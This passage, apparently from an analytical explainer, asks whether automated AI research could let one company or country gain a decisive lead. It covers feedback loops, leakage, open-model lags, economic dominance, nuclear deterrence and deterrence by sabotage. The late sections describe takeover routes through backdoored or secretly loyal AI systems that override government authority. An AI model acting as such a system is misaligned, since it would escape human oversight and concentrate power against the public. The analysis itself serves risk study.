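Davidson and Houlden tested this by halving the length of training whenever software progress doubled in speed. The chance of making three years of progress in one year hardly changed, partly because the same rule lets training get longer when progress slows, which softens the slowdown. The test assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, but Ord doubts that generation times can shrink without limit. The length of the first training runs affects the result only through the estimate of the initial speed-up,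 which is based largely on researchers' guesses.

Data could also slow progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. There is a limit to how well developers can filter text from the internet, but Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems might be able to produce much of the data needed for later stages of training, including new practice tasks.

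Forethought's estimate of how far software is from its ceiling depends heavily on guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate research would take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They then list ways to learn more efficiently than people do. For example, little of what an AI researcher learns in life is relevant to AI research, and the brain learns from very little data for its number of connections. Allowing for uncertainty at both stages, they put the ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first such AI.

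That would be a very large extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic training task fell about 700-fold in seven years. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two sceptics of a software intelligence explosion, doubt that one would produce more than a tenfold gain, which is only about a year of progress at the recent pace. The simulations do not cover this possibility, because even their lowest ceiling leaves room for six years of progress.

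### The loop in late 2026

Forethought's simulations start with fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the partly automated research loop of 2026 is "not currently strong enough" to accelerate without growth in human staff or computing power, though it seems to be getting stronger.

They break the loop into three steps and multiply their strengths:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
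- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of its three steps' strengths is above 1. The first step has an estimated strength of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The third has an estimated strength of about 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

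The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

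Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Both surveys rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which may be inaccurate. Research output also tends to rise less than the productivity of individual workers, because research depends on more than labour.

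The conclusion could still be wrong in the other direction. In one estimate the economists collected, overall algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain is enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than the economists assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

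An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have been worth more than 15%. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists described the calibration as "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI companies have published other signs of faster work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the number of lines of code each engineer adds per day has risen eightfold since 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. These are the company's own figures, and neither measures how quickly AI is improving. An engineer who adds eight times as much code may not find eight times as many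 useful ideas.

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest can also become a bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

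Research might therefore speed up for a while and then stall. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. They note that several prominent observers think agents have so far found only the easy improvements. Current systems often beat people at well-defined optimization problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail at many complex debugging tasks. Each new model may find harder improvements, so a stall at one level of ability need not be permanent.

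The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it has not seen progress flatten so far. This is weak evidence, since progress can look smooth until shortly before a bottleneck takes effect. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says it is unknown when such limits would begin to slow automated research.

### When cost protects the leader

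The expense of chips, electricity and experiments can slow automated research without narrowing the gap between a leader and its rivals, if it slows every project equally. In the earlier example, the leader doubles its capability every month and is 16 times as capable as a rival four months behind. If a shortage of chips doubles the time each improvement takes, the ratio falls to 4 as long as the rival stays four months behind. But if the rival has to do the same slow research to catch up, its delay also doubles, to eight months, and the leader remains 16 times as capable. Governments and coalitions would still have twice as long to respond.

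Some obstacles affect only certain AI projects. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This may hold back American companies while their competitors abroad keep building. A worldwide chip shortage would affect everyone, but the richest buyers could still outbid the rest.

High costs protect the richest project most when AI does all the research. A company with human researchers can make up for having fewer chips by hiring better people. When the researchers are AI systems, a company's chips determine both how many researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. Using Forethought's median estimate of how much parallel work is wasted, a company with ten times as many chips as a rival and equally good software would improve its software about four times as fast. A shortage of computing power that slows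 the leader would slow a poorer rival even more.

An advantage can also grow through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which in turn lead to better AI. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. However, investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, and they can back the runner-up if they think it might overtake the leader. The economic loop is also slower than the software loop because companies must order chips and build data centres.

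### When copying is cheaper than inventing

A follower that learns what the leader found can avoid much of the expense, because most of the leader's experiments fail or lead nowhere. If experiments take 90% of the research computing power, a follower that knew exactly what worked could, at the extreme, reproduce the result with the remaining 10%. It would save less in practice, since it would have to adapt the method to its own systems and run some tests. It would also need time for the final training run.

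A follower can also save money by waiting. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. At the fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost $250 million next year and about $250,000 in six years. A rival six months behind the leader would pay half as much as the leader did. The prices companies charge for a given level of performance have fallen even faster, by 5 to 13 times a year in the studies they cite, partly because of competition.

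But that discount depends on the rival getting better algorithms. Computing power per dollar grows only about 1.5 times a year from better hardware, so a rival relying on hardware alone would save just 18% by waiting six months. To get the rest of the discount, it would have to develop better algorithms through its own research or learn how others did.

Expensive experiments can protect a leader's advantage or put it at risk, depending on how well the leader keeps the results secret. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on experiments to find a training method that fits on two pages. If the method stays secret, a rival may have to spend billions to discover it. But if an employee takes those two pages to the rival, the rival can skip most of the experiments and spend the money on chips.

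## Whether improvements stay inside the project that makes them

Rivals may learn of a company's advance from an employee who brings them two pages describing it, but they may also read about it in a paper, train on what the company's systems produce, steal it, take a hint from an announcement, or discover it themselves. Automated research would speed up some of these routes and slow down others.

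### How an advance gets out

A published paper can reveal a whole method to every rival at once, and the rivals' AI systems could start testing it the same day. But automating research might also reduce the number of papers. Human researchers, unlike AI systems, have a personal reason to publish, because papers help them find their next job. A company whose AI does the research would therefore face less pressure from its own staff to share the results.

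People who change jobs also carry knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which promising ideas failed. Suppose a researcher takes three months to leave one company and settle in at another. When she starts to use her knowledge, it is less than one doubling old if the first company's systems double in capability every four months, but more than six doublings old if they double every two weeks. She would also know less to begin with if AI had done most of the work, so automation makes job changes less effective at spreading knowledge.

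Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gains abilities that show in the answers, without learning how the rival produced them. Automation makes this easier, because AI can choose the questions and sort the answers. The leader can prevent distillation by refusing to sell access, or limit it by selling a weaker model than the one it uses.

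How much distillation transfers is uncertain. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the results of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a joint British and American test of hacking ability. The test used 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 set a new high for models whose weights anyone can download, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't reach the hardest levels. A model that had learned from another's answers might well do better on common tasks than on hard ones, but so might a model whose developer had fewer chips.

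A thief who steals a method still has to train a model with it, but one who steals weights has the leader's current model at once. If AI does the leader's research, that model is more than a product, because a thief with enough chips can also use it to develop the next one. Automating research therefore makes a successful theft more valuable, even if it also makes theft harder.

Announcing that something works reveals much less, but companies can hardly avoid it if they want customers. Suppose a rival has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. Finding the right one by testing them in turn takes five and a half months on average. If an announcement shows which idea is right, the rival needs only one month. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models in September 2024, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing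 power for thinking. Davidson believes this made similar systems much easier to reproduce, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one the following January. If automated researchers tested ideas ten times as fast, the announcement would save the rival two weeks instead of four and a half months, but with research moving that quickly, two weeks might matter just as much.

Secrecy doesn't stop rivals from finding the same improvement independently, since they start from the same published research and run into the same obstacles. Automating research speeds up this rediscovery, by an amount that depends on the rival's own AI and chips. Suppose AI makes the leader's research a hundred times faster and the rival's ten times faster. A discovery that would have taken the rival ten months now takes one, but the leader does ten times as much research as the rival in that month, so the rival still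 falls further behind.

### When few people know the secrets

Kokotajlo expects spying to become harder once AI does the research, and thinks a company could prevent leaks by its AI systems more easily than leaks by thousands of people. A project further ahead would also have better AI to defend its computers.

Davidson agreed that spying would become much less effective, but he doubted that spying accounts for much of the spread of technology today. He thought selling o1 and publishing about it had probably done more. A company that replaces its staff still has reasons to sell its products and to impress investors.

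The argument also assumes that the AI systems can be trusted. A company that relied on them to guard its secrets would need to know that none would leak information, whether by design or because an outsider had tricked it. The number of people who know the secrets also wouldn't fall immediately. While people still choose the research directions and approve the large experiments, a few of them might understand the whole programme, which would make each one a better target than any ordinary employee is now.

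Secrecy would be strongest in a project that had fully automated its research, reliably controlled its AI systems, and could afford not to sell its best model. A project that had fully automated its research but met neither of the other conditions might still leak a great deal.

### How far behind the followers are

In mid-2026 no company seemed to be far ahead of all the others. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader by June 2026, and the models that led after GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks.

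The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI held the lead from April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, with four consecutive leading models (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro). GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 after only 61 days, but rival companies took more than three months to surpass GPT-5.

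By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI then regained the lead in December and still had it in June 2026, but the margins were small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 161.0, compared with 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. That difference of 0.3 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. It represents about a week of progress, since the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and revises old scores as it adds tests. In a slightly earlier edition of the scores, Google also led for two weeks in early 2026.

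Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better test of how soon an ability becomes available to everyone. Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed models for each day from January to late May 2026. It measured how long ago the leading closed model had last been not clearly better than that open model, and the average lag was four months. This method favours open models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

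*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar lag in hacking ability. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations, and the networks had no active defenders.

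Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored almost exactly as high as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. Even among models that fit on a consumer graphics card, the best open ones trailed the frontier by a year or less, Epoch AI found in 2025.

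None of these lags distinguishes copying from independent discovery, but their trend is a clue. If progress had sped up mainly through shared ideas, the reasoning that led Kokotajlo to withdraw his argument suggests that the lags should have shortened. The cyber gap did shrink, from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But on the general index, the gap between open and closed models grew from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in early 2026. Faster progress has therefore not yet clearly shortened or lengthened the lag.

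### What release dates leave out

These comparisons all use models that outsiders can test, but a lead in self-improvement depends on the models a company uses for its own research. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

Its data, for example, list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, as "unreleased" and give it no score on the index. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has no score either, although AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. AISI adds that the 4-to-7-month gap does not predict whether open models will match those jumps as quickly.

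Even when a company releases a model, the delay before release can change who seems to be ahead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index for about three weeks from late March 2025, until OpenAI released o3. But OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December, so it was probably ahead for at least part of that time, although the version it released may have differed from the one it announced.

A company's lead in research can be much longer than its lead in public releases. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for five months before releasing it, while a rival waits only one month. If the rival's releases trail the leader's by four months, its research trails by eight. If both companies wait equally long, the gap between releases matches the gap in research, and if the rival waits longer, the release gap overstates the leader's advantage. To estimate the real lead, outsiders would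 need to know how long each company waits. Automated research also gives companies a new reason to wait longer, because a model that helps improve the next one may be worth more inside the company than on the market.

### When laboratories amplify one another

Keeping discoveries secret also has a cost if a project still needs other people's ideas. Mikhail Burtsev examines this in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which describes each laboratory with a reproduction number, much like the number that determines whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies away:

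R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose one unit of extra capability could raise research productivity by 6%, but only half of that gain survives. If the same unit makes further progress 4% harder, R is 0.75. If the company fixes its bottlenecks so that 80% of the gain survives, R rises to 1.2. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Even when they fade, AI can still speed up research considerably.

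For several laboratories, Burtsev replaces the single number with a matrix that shows how much an improvement in each laboratory contributes to the next round of progress in that laboratory and in each of the others. The reproduction number of the whole network is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which improvements eventually multiply in each round.

For example, suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6. One unit of improvement in any of them leads to 0.6 units there and, through spillover, 0.3 in each of the other two, for a total of 1.2. The next round produces 1.44. The network is self-amplifying even though no laboratory would be on its own. This is close to Hanson's view that a whole industry, rather than one project, would have the faster growth rate.

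If A now cuts itself off, its own number is only 0.6 and the combined number for B and C is 0.9, so both sides fall below the threshold. If A instead stops publishing but keeps reading what the others publish, B and C are still at 0.9, so improvements fade across the network, including the part that A depends on. In this example, A can't keep a self-amplifying process to itself, because that process depends on the others.

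That changes if A automates more of its research and its own number rises to 1.1. A can then stop exchanging improvements with other projects and still amplify its own. A project might therefore share freely while it needs the others and stop once it doesn't, so early openness is weak evidence that improvements will keep spreading later.

A closed laboratory may also have a shorter development cycle. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than ln(R) divided by the length of the cycle, however fast research gets. With an R of 1.2, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double if the cycle is 0.5 years, and at least 1.1 years if the cycle is 0.3 years. A laboratory that gives up some outside ideas can partly make up for the loss by using its own sooner.

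Burtsev simulates three ways of organizing research. Capability runs from 0 in 2026 to 1 at the ceiling of present methods, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The times are for the first laboratory to reach each level:

| Scenario | Research effort | Cycle | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 years | 16.53 years | 6.13 years |
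| Open network, strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 years | 12.58 years | 2.82 years |
| Global competition, uneven exchange | 1.2 | 1 year | 8.97 years | 13.42 years | 4.45 years |

In the closed scenario, the leading laboratory starts with a reproduction number of 1 and the other two start below 1. The three gradually diverge as the differences between their internal loops accumulate. In the open scenario, every laboratory is below 1 by itself, but exchange between them raises the network above 1. The network then gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time, despite putting in less effort.

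These times are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev set the overall timescale so that, without any feedback from AI, the model would reach AGI in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or the links between laboratories, so he chose values that illustrate different mechanisms. The three scenarios also differ in effort, cycle length and exchange, so they don't isolate the effect of openness. The table doesn't show how far behind the second laboratory is, because it gives only the first one's times.

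The model shows that secrecy can slow the project that practises it. To find out whether secrecy would slow a real company, researchers would have to measure how much of the company's progress comes from outside, and whether its own research would keep accelerating without those outside contributions.

### Which loops one project could contain

How much a project depends on others also depends on what it has to improve. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion. The first relies on better software alone. The second also needs better chip technology, and the third needs AI and robots to build more chip factories as well. Its rough estimates, which leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, are:

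| What AI improves | Who controls it | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of AI chips and algorithms | About 50% | 12 powers of ten |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with the semiconductor industry | About 75% | 18 powers of ten |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | The same groups, with much of the industrial base | About 90% | 23 powers of ten |

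A single project could contain the software feedback loop more easily than any other, but that loop is also the least likely to keep accelerating. A company with enough chips can develop, test and use better software inside its own data centres. Forethought thinks a large software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States, where most AI chips and leading developers are.

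A project would find it much harder to keep progress in chip technology to itself. Much of the necessary knowledge belongs to specialists at companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch machine maker ASML, who often pass it on from master to apprentice. AI companies don't have this knowledge, so they can't easily train their systems on it. Even after finding a better design, an AI company would have to wait for the chips to be made. Forethought estimates that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year, though a company could get enough for its largest training runs sooner.

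Building more factories would also involve miners, construction firms and power companies. A new chip factory takes years to build. China and the Gulf states might play a large part because they can expand industry quickly. No AI company could do all this unnoticed, and governments would have time to bargain over the results.

Much therefore depends on how much software can improve before a project needs the rest of the industry. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows and the chip loops gradually take over. A leader would have a large but temporary advantage in software, and rivals could catch up while everyone waited for new factories. In another scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in designing and making chips before progress slows. The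 leader might then extend its advantage to hardware.

The leading project would still need suppliers, but it wouldn't have to share its improvements with them. A company can design its own chips, pay a manufacturer to make them, and reserve most of the factory's output for itself. Without such an arrangement, a chipmaker that uses the leader's AI to improve its products can sell the improved products to the leader's rivals.

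## When a lead in capability becomes decisive

A project that keeps every improvement to itself has better AI, but not yet a decisive lead. If its system designs a cheap missile interceptor in an afternoon, somebody must still build a factory, test the interceptor and deploy thousands of them. Meanwhile, a rival six months behind may arrive at a similar design. The leader has to finish these slower steps before others catch up or stop it. Those steps depend on whether it tries to outgrow other countries' economies, overpower their armed forces or gain control of a government from within.

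### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The economic route needn't involve attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this, and he calls the piece speculative.

The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow by 3% a year, it always will be. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. His model is a hyperbola:

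Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The larger economy grows faster at every moment. If one country starts with twice the output of another, it has 3 times as much when 50% of the time to its asymptote has passed, 11 times at 90%, and 101 times at 99%.

Davidson also gives a version that needs no asymptote. A country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

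Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States couldn't easily bargain for a larger share, because its trading partners would know that its share would shrink towards zero without them.

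AI itself might lift a country over the threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, though this is a weak precedent because the rise took four centuries and ended far short of half. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The same increase would give China two-thirds.

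An alliance might start above half. Davidson counts the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, whose shares add up to about 50.5% by his rounded figures. Without Australia, the smallest of them, the alliance would fall below half.

But no country or alliance can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output were doubling every year or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also threaten a break to get trade terms that preserve its majority, or withdraw from trade gradually.

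He therefore doesn't find losing output to self-sufficiency a convincing objection, but he assumes in his example that a break reduces both sides' output by the same proportion. Suppose instead that a country with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of its production, while the others lose only one-third of theirs. The country would then have about 43% of the new total, and the others would be on course to outgrow it.

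### Why technology might spread anyway

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Countries behind the frontier can grow quickly by copying, and anyone who buys a chip, a phone or a robot can take it apart.

He also expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Cognitive work is most valuable in combination with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI system might therefore direct workers in a German factory as they build improved robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners might keep most of the profit. Even if the owners didn't, the German government could tax it.

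The American government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose a lot of revenue, and Chinese competitors might take the business. Many Americans would also object to making the whole world poorer, including themselves, to dominate other democracies. Davidson thinks two kinds of actor would be more willing. An alliance might extend today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power in Washington might use obedient AI to block any trade that helped foreigners catch up. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion, and he is unsure whether any country would make one.

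An alliance that did so would also set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can unite and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, and that a single country would face less risk because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

His second argument is about resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might have only a temporary advantage, since others could catch up once its technology reached a ceiling. But if it took 90% of the solar system's available energy before they did, it could make the advantage permanent. Whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of the energy depends on how much the first arrivals can claim, which Davidson leaves open.

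### Small countries and single companies

A single company would start with a tiny share of world output. An appendix to the Forethought piece describes a scenario in which the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The company would then control nearly all cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but would still need factories and machines.

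The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. But he expects a doubling to take about a year when AI first reaches human level, and at that rate $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that he should start counting after rapid software progress had ended, because the company's AI would then be far better at designing robots. This raised his estimate of a company's chances, though he still thought it would probably fail.

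Kokotajlo disagreed with him about both small countries and companies. He argued that a company could sell medicines, software and games and spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour to build a robot economy. It would keep its best AI and sell only its second-best. By the time its customers had accumulated a lot of cash, the company would control most of what was worth buying. He thought Israel could do the same if it had superintelligence and the United States was still six months away. Israel's factories would be mass-producing advanced robots and weapons while the United States was still converting its factories to make its first.

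Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree largely about how fast industry can grow and how much bargaining power existing firms would have. Davidson pointed out that ASML could turn down a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the second-placed one. Kokotajlo answered that the leader might buy ASML, bribe its employees or pay its suppliers to provide parts for a competing machine. Davidson thought this last option would still take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of its suppliers' output.

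In that discussion, Davidson suggested that a company could plausibly have a six-month lead and $250 billion of physical capital. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $16 trillion when the lead ran out. To pass $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital about every 17 days. Kokotajlo described a faster route, in which superintelligent AI designs molecular machinery and builds it in under three months, using laboratories around the world. He put the chance of this between 5% and 50%.

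### Military superiority and nuclear deterrence

A country can be far richer and more advanced than its rivals and still be unable to dominate them. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't push Russia very far on matters Russian leaders consider vital, because they might use nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this objection with Davidson. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, set out the argument in an interview that Rodriguez recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025.

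Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. An attacker could remove it by destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, by disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, or by building missile defences that stop the retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI could help with all three, but that an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success before striking.

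Submarines show how demanding this is. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might pick out faint traces by combining data from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to destroy them all. If it has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten is only 60%. Even at 99% each, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives.

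Missile launchers that move by road are easier targets, since AI is good at finding patterns in satellite images, but netting and decoys are cheap defenses. Nobody could test the whole attack beforehand, so a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons trusting that an AI system had found every target.

Some people expect a large enough lead to overcome all this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He suggested that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

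*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a more detailed version of this argument. Pimpale thinks deterrence has lasted mainly because disarming a nuclear power costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the side building missiles can always afford to add more missiles than the other can stop. If AI brought the price of an interceptor down to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. The leader could then afford radar satellites to spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

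Pimpale expects AI to be able to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his interceptor example, however, the cost falls a hundredfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. He also cites two rocket companies' accounts, in which research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all that work for free, a rocket would still cost between a third and a half as much as before. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would have to make production and parts much cheaper too. Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of many parts mostly reflects design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

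These projects would probably take years and would be hard to hide, so a lead of a few months would not be enough unless AI also greatly shortened construction. Davidson replied to Winter-Levy that a country with an enormous economic lead would eventually find a way to remove its rivals' second-strike capability. That may be right, but the country would first have to build that lead while its rivals still had their weapons.

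A very fast takeoff could change the balance. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened states adapt. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States could track Soviet submarines fairly well, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Faster AI progress could create similar periods of vulnerability before the defender knew about them. Rivals would notice an ocean full of new sensors, but they might not notice that an AI had become much better at interpreting pictures the attacker already had.

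Even then, he expects armed forces to lag behind the technology, because they would have to test the system, change their plans and rehearse an attack with thousands of steps and no room for error. The defender could start with simpler moves, such as sending more submarines to sea or moving its launchers more often.

### Gaining control of a state from within

A company or small group that took over an existing government would gain an army, a tax base and an industrial economy without building them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes possible "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system uses it to override political and military authority. An engineer or a hacker might do this through a hidden backdoor. The survey also cites Davidson and two co-authors, who warn that the leaders of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to them, especially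 after AI has replaced the employees who might have objected.

This route requires few new factories, but the government must depend on the AI first. A secretly loyal system that drafts memos gives its makers far less power than one that runs military communications. Officials might take years to trust AI with such work, but those years could pass while the company was still an ordinary supplier without a great lead. Its technical advantage might then matter mainly because it helped the company win the contract. If the government bought AI from several companies and used each system to check the others, a plot would be harder to carry out.

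Kokotajlo thinks political moves can be quick. He imagines a company telling the government that the United States should merge its AI projects to beat China, then arranging for its own executives or AI to run the merged project. The company would gain its rivals' chips without outbidding or sabotaging them. Davidson agrees that something like this is plausible, but a government would have strong national-security reasons to intervene if it saw a company gaining so much power.

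A group that seized the American government would inherit the largest economy and a nuclear arsenal, but it still would not control the world, because Russia and China would have their own nuclear weapons. The group might be better able than an elected government to follow Davidson's economic route, because it could forbid companies to trade with foreigners without regard for the harm to voters.

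### Acting before the gap opens

Rivals that expect to lose everything later have a reason to act early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to disable any foreign AI project that seems close to giving its owner overwhelming power. A state might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before its rival's AI became powerful enough to threaten it.

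Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that leading projects are very exposed. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself better, but only by taking time and money away from research.

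States also have to know when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose fully autonomous AI research as one line that a project should not cross. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, replied that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that states could agree to draw the line earlier. But outsiders may not find out straight away that AI has taken over research inside a company, and a three-month delay would leave them only one month of a four-month interval.

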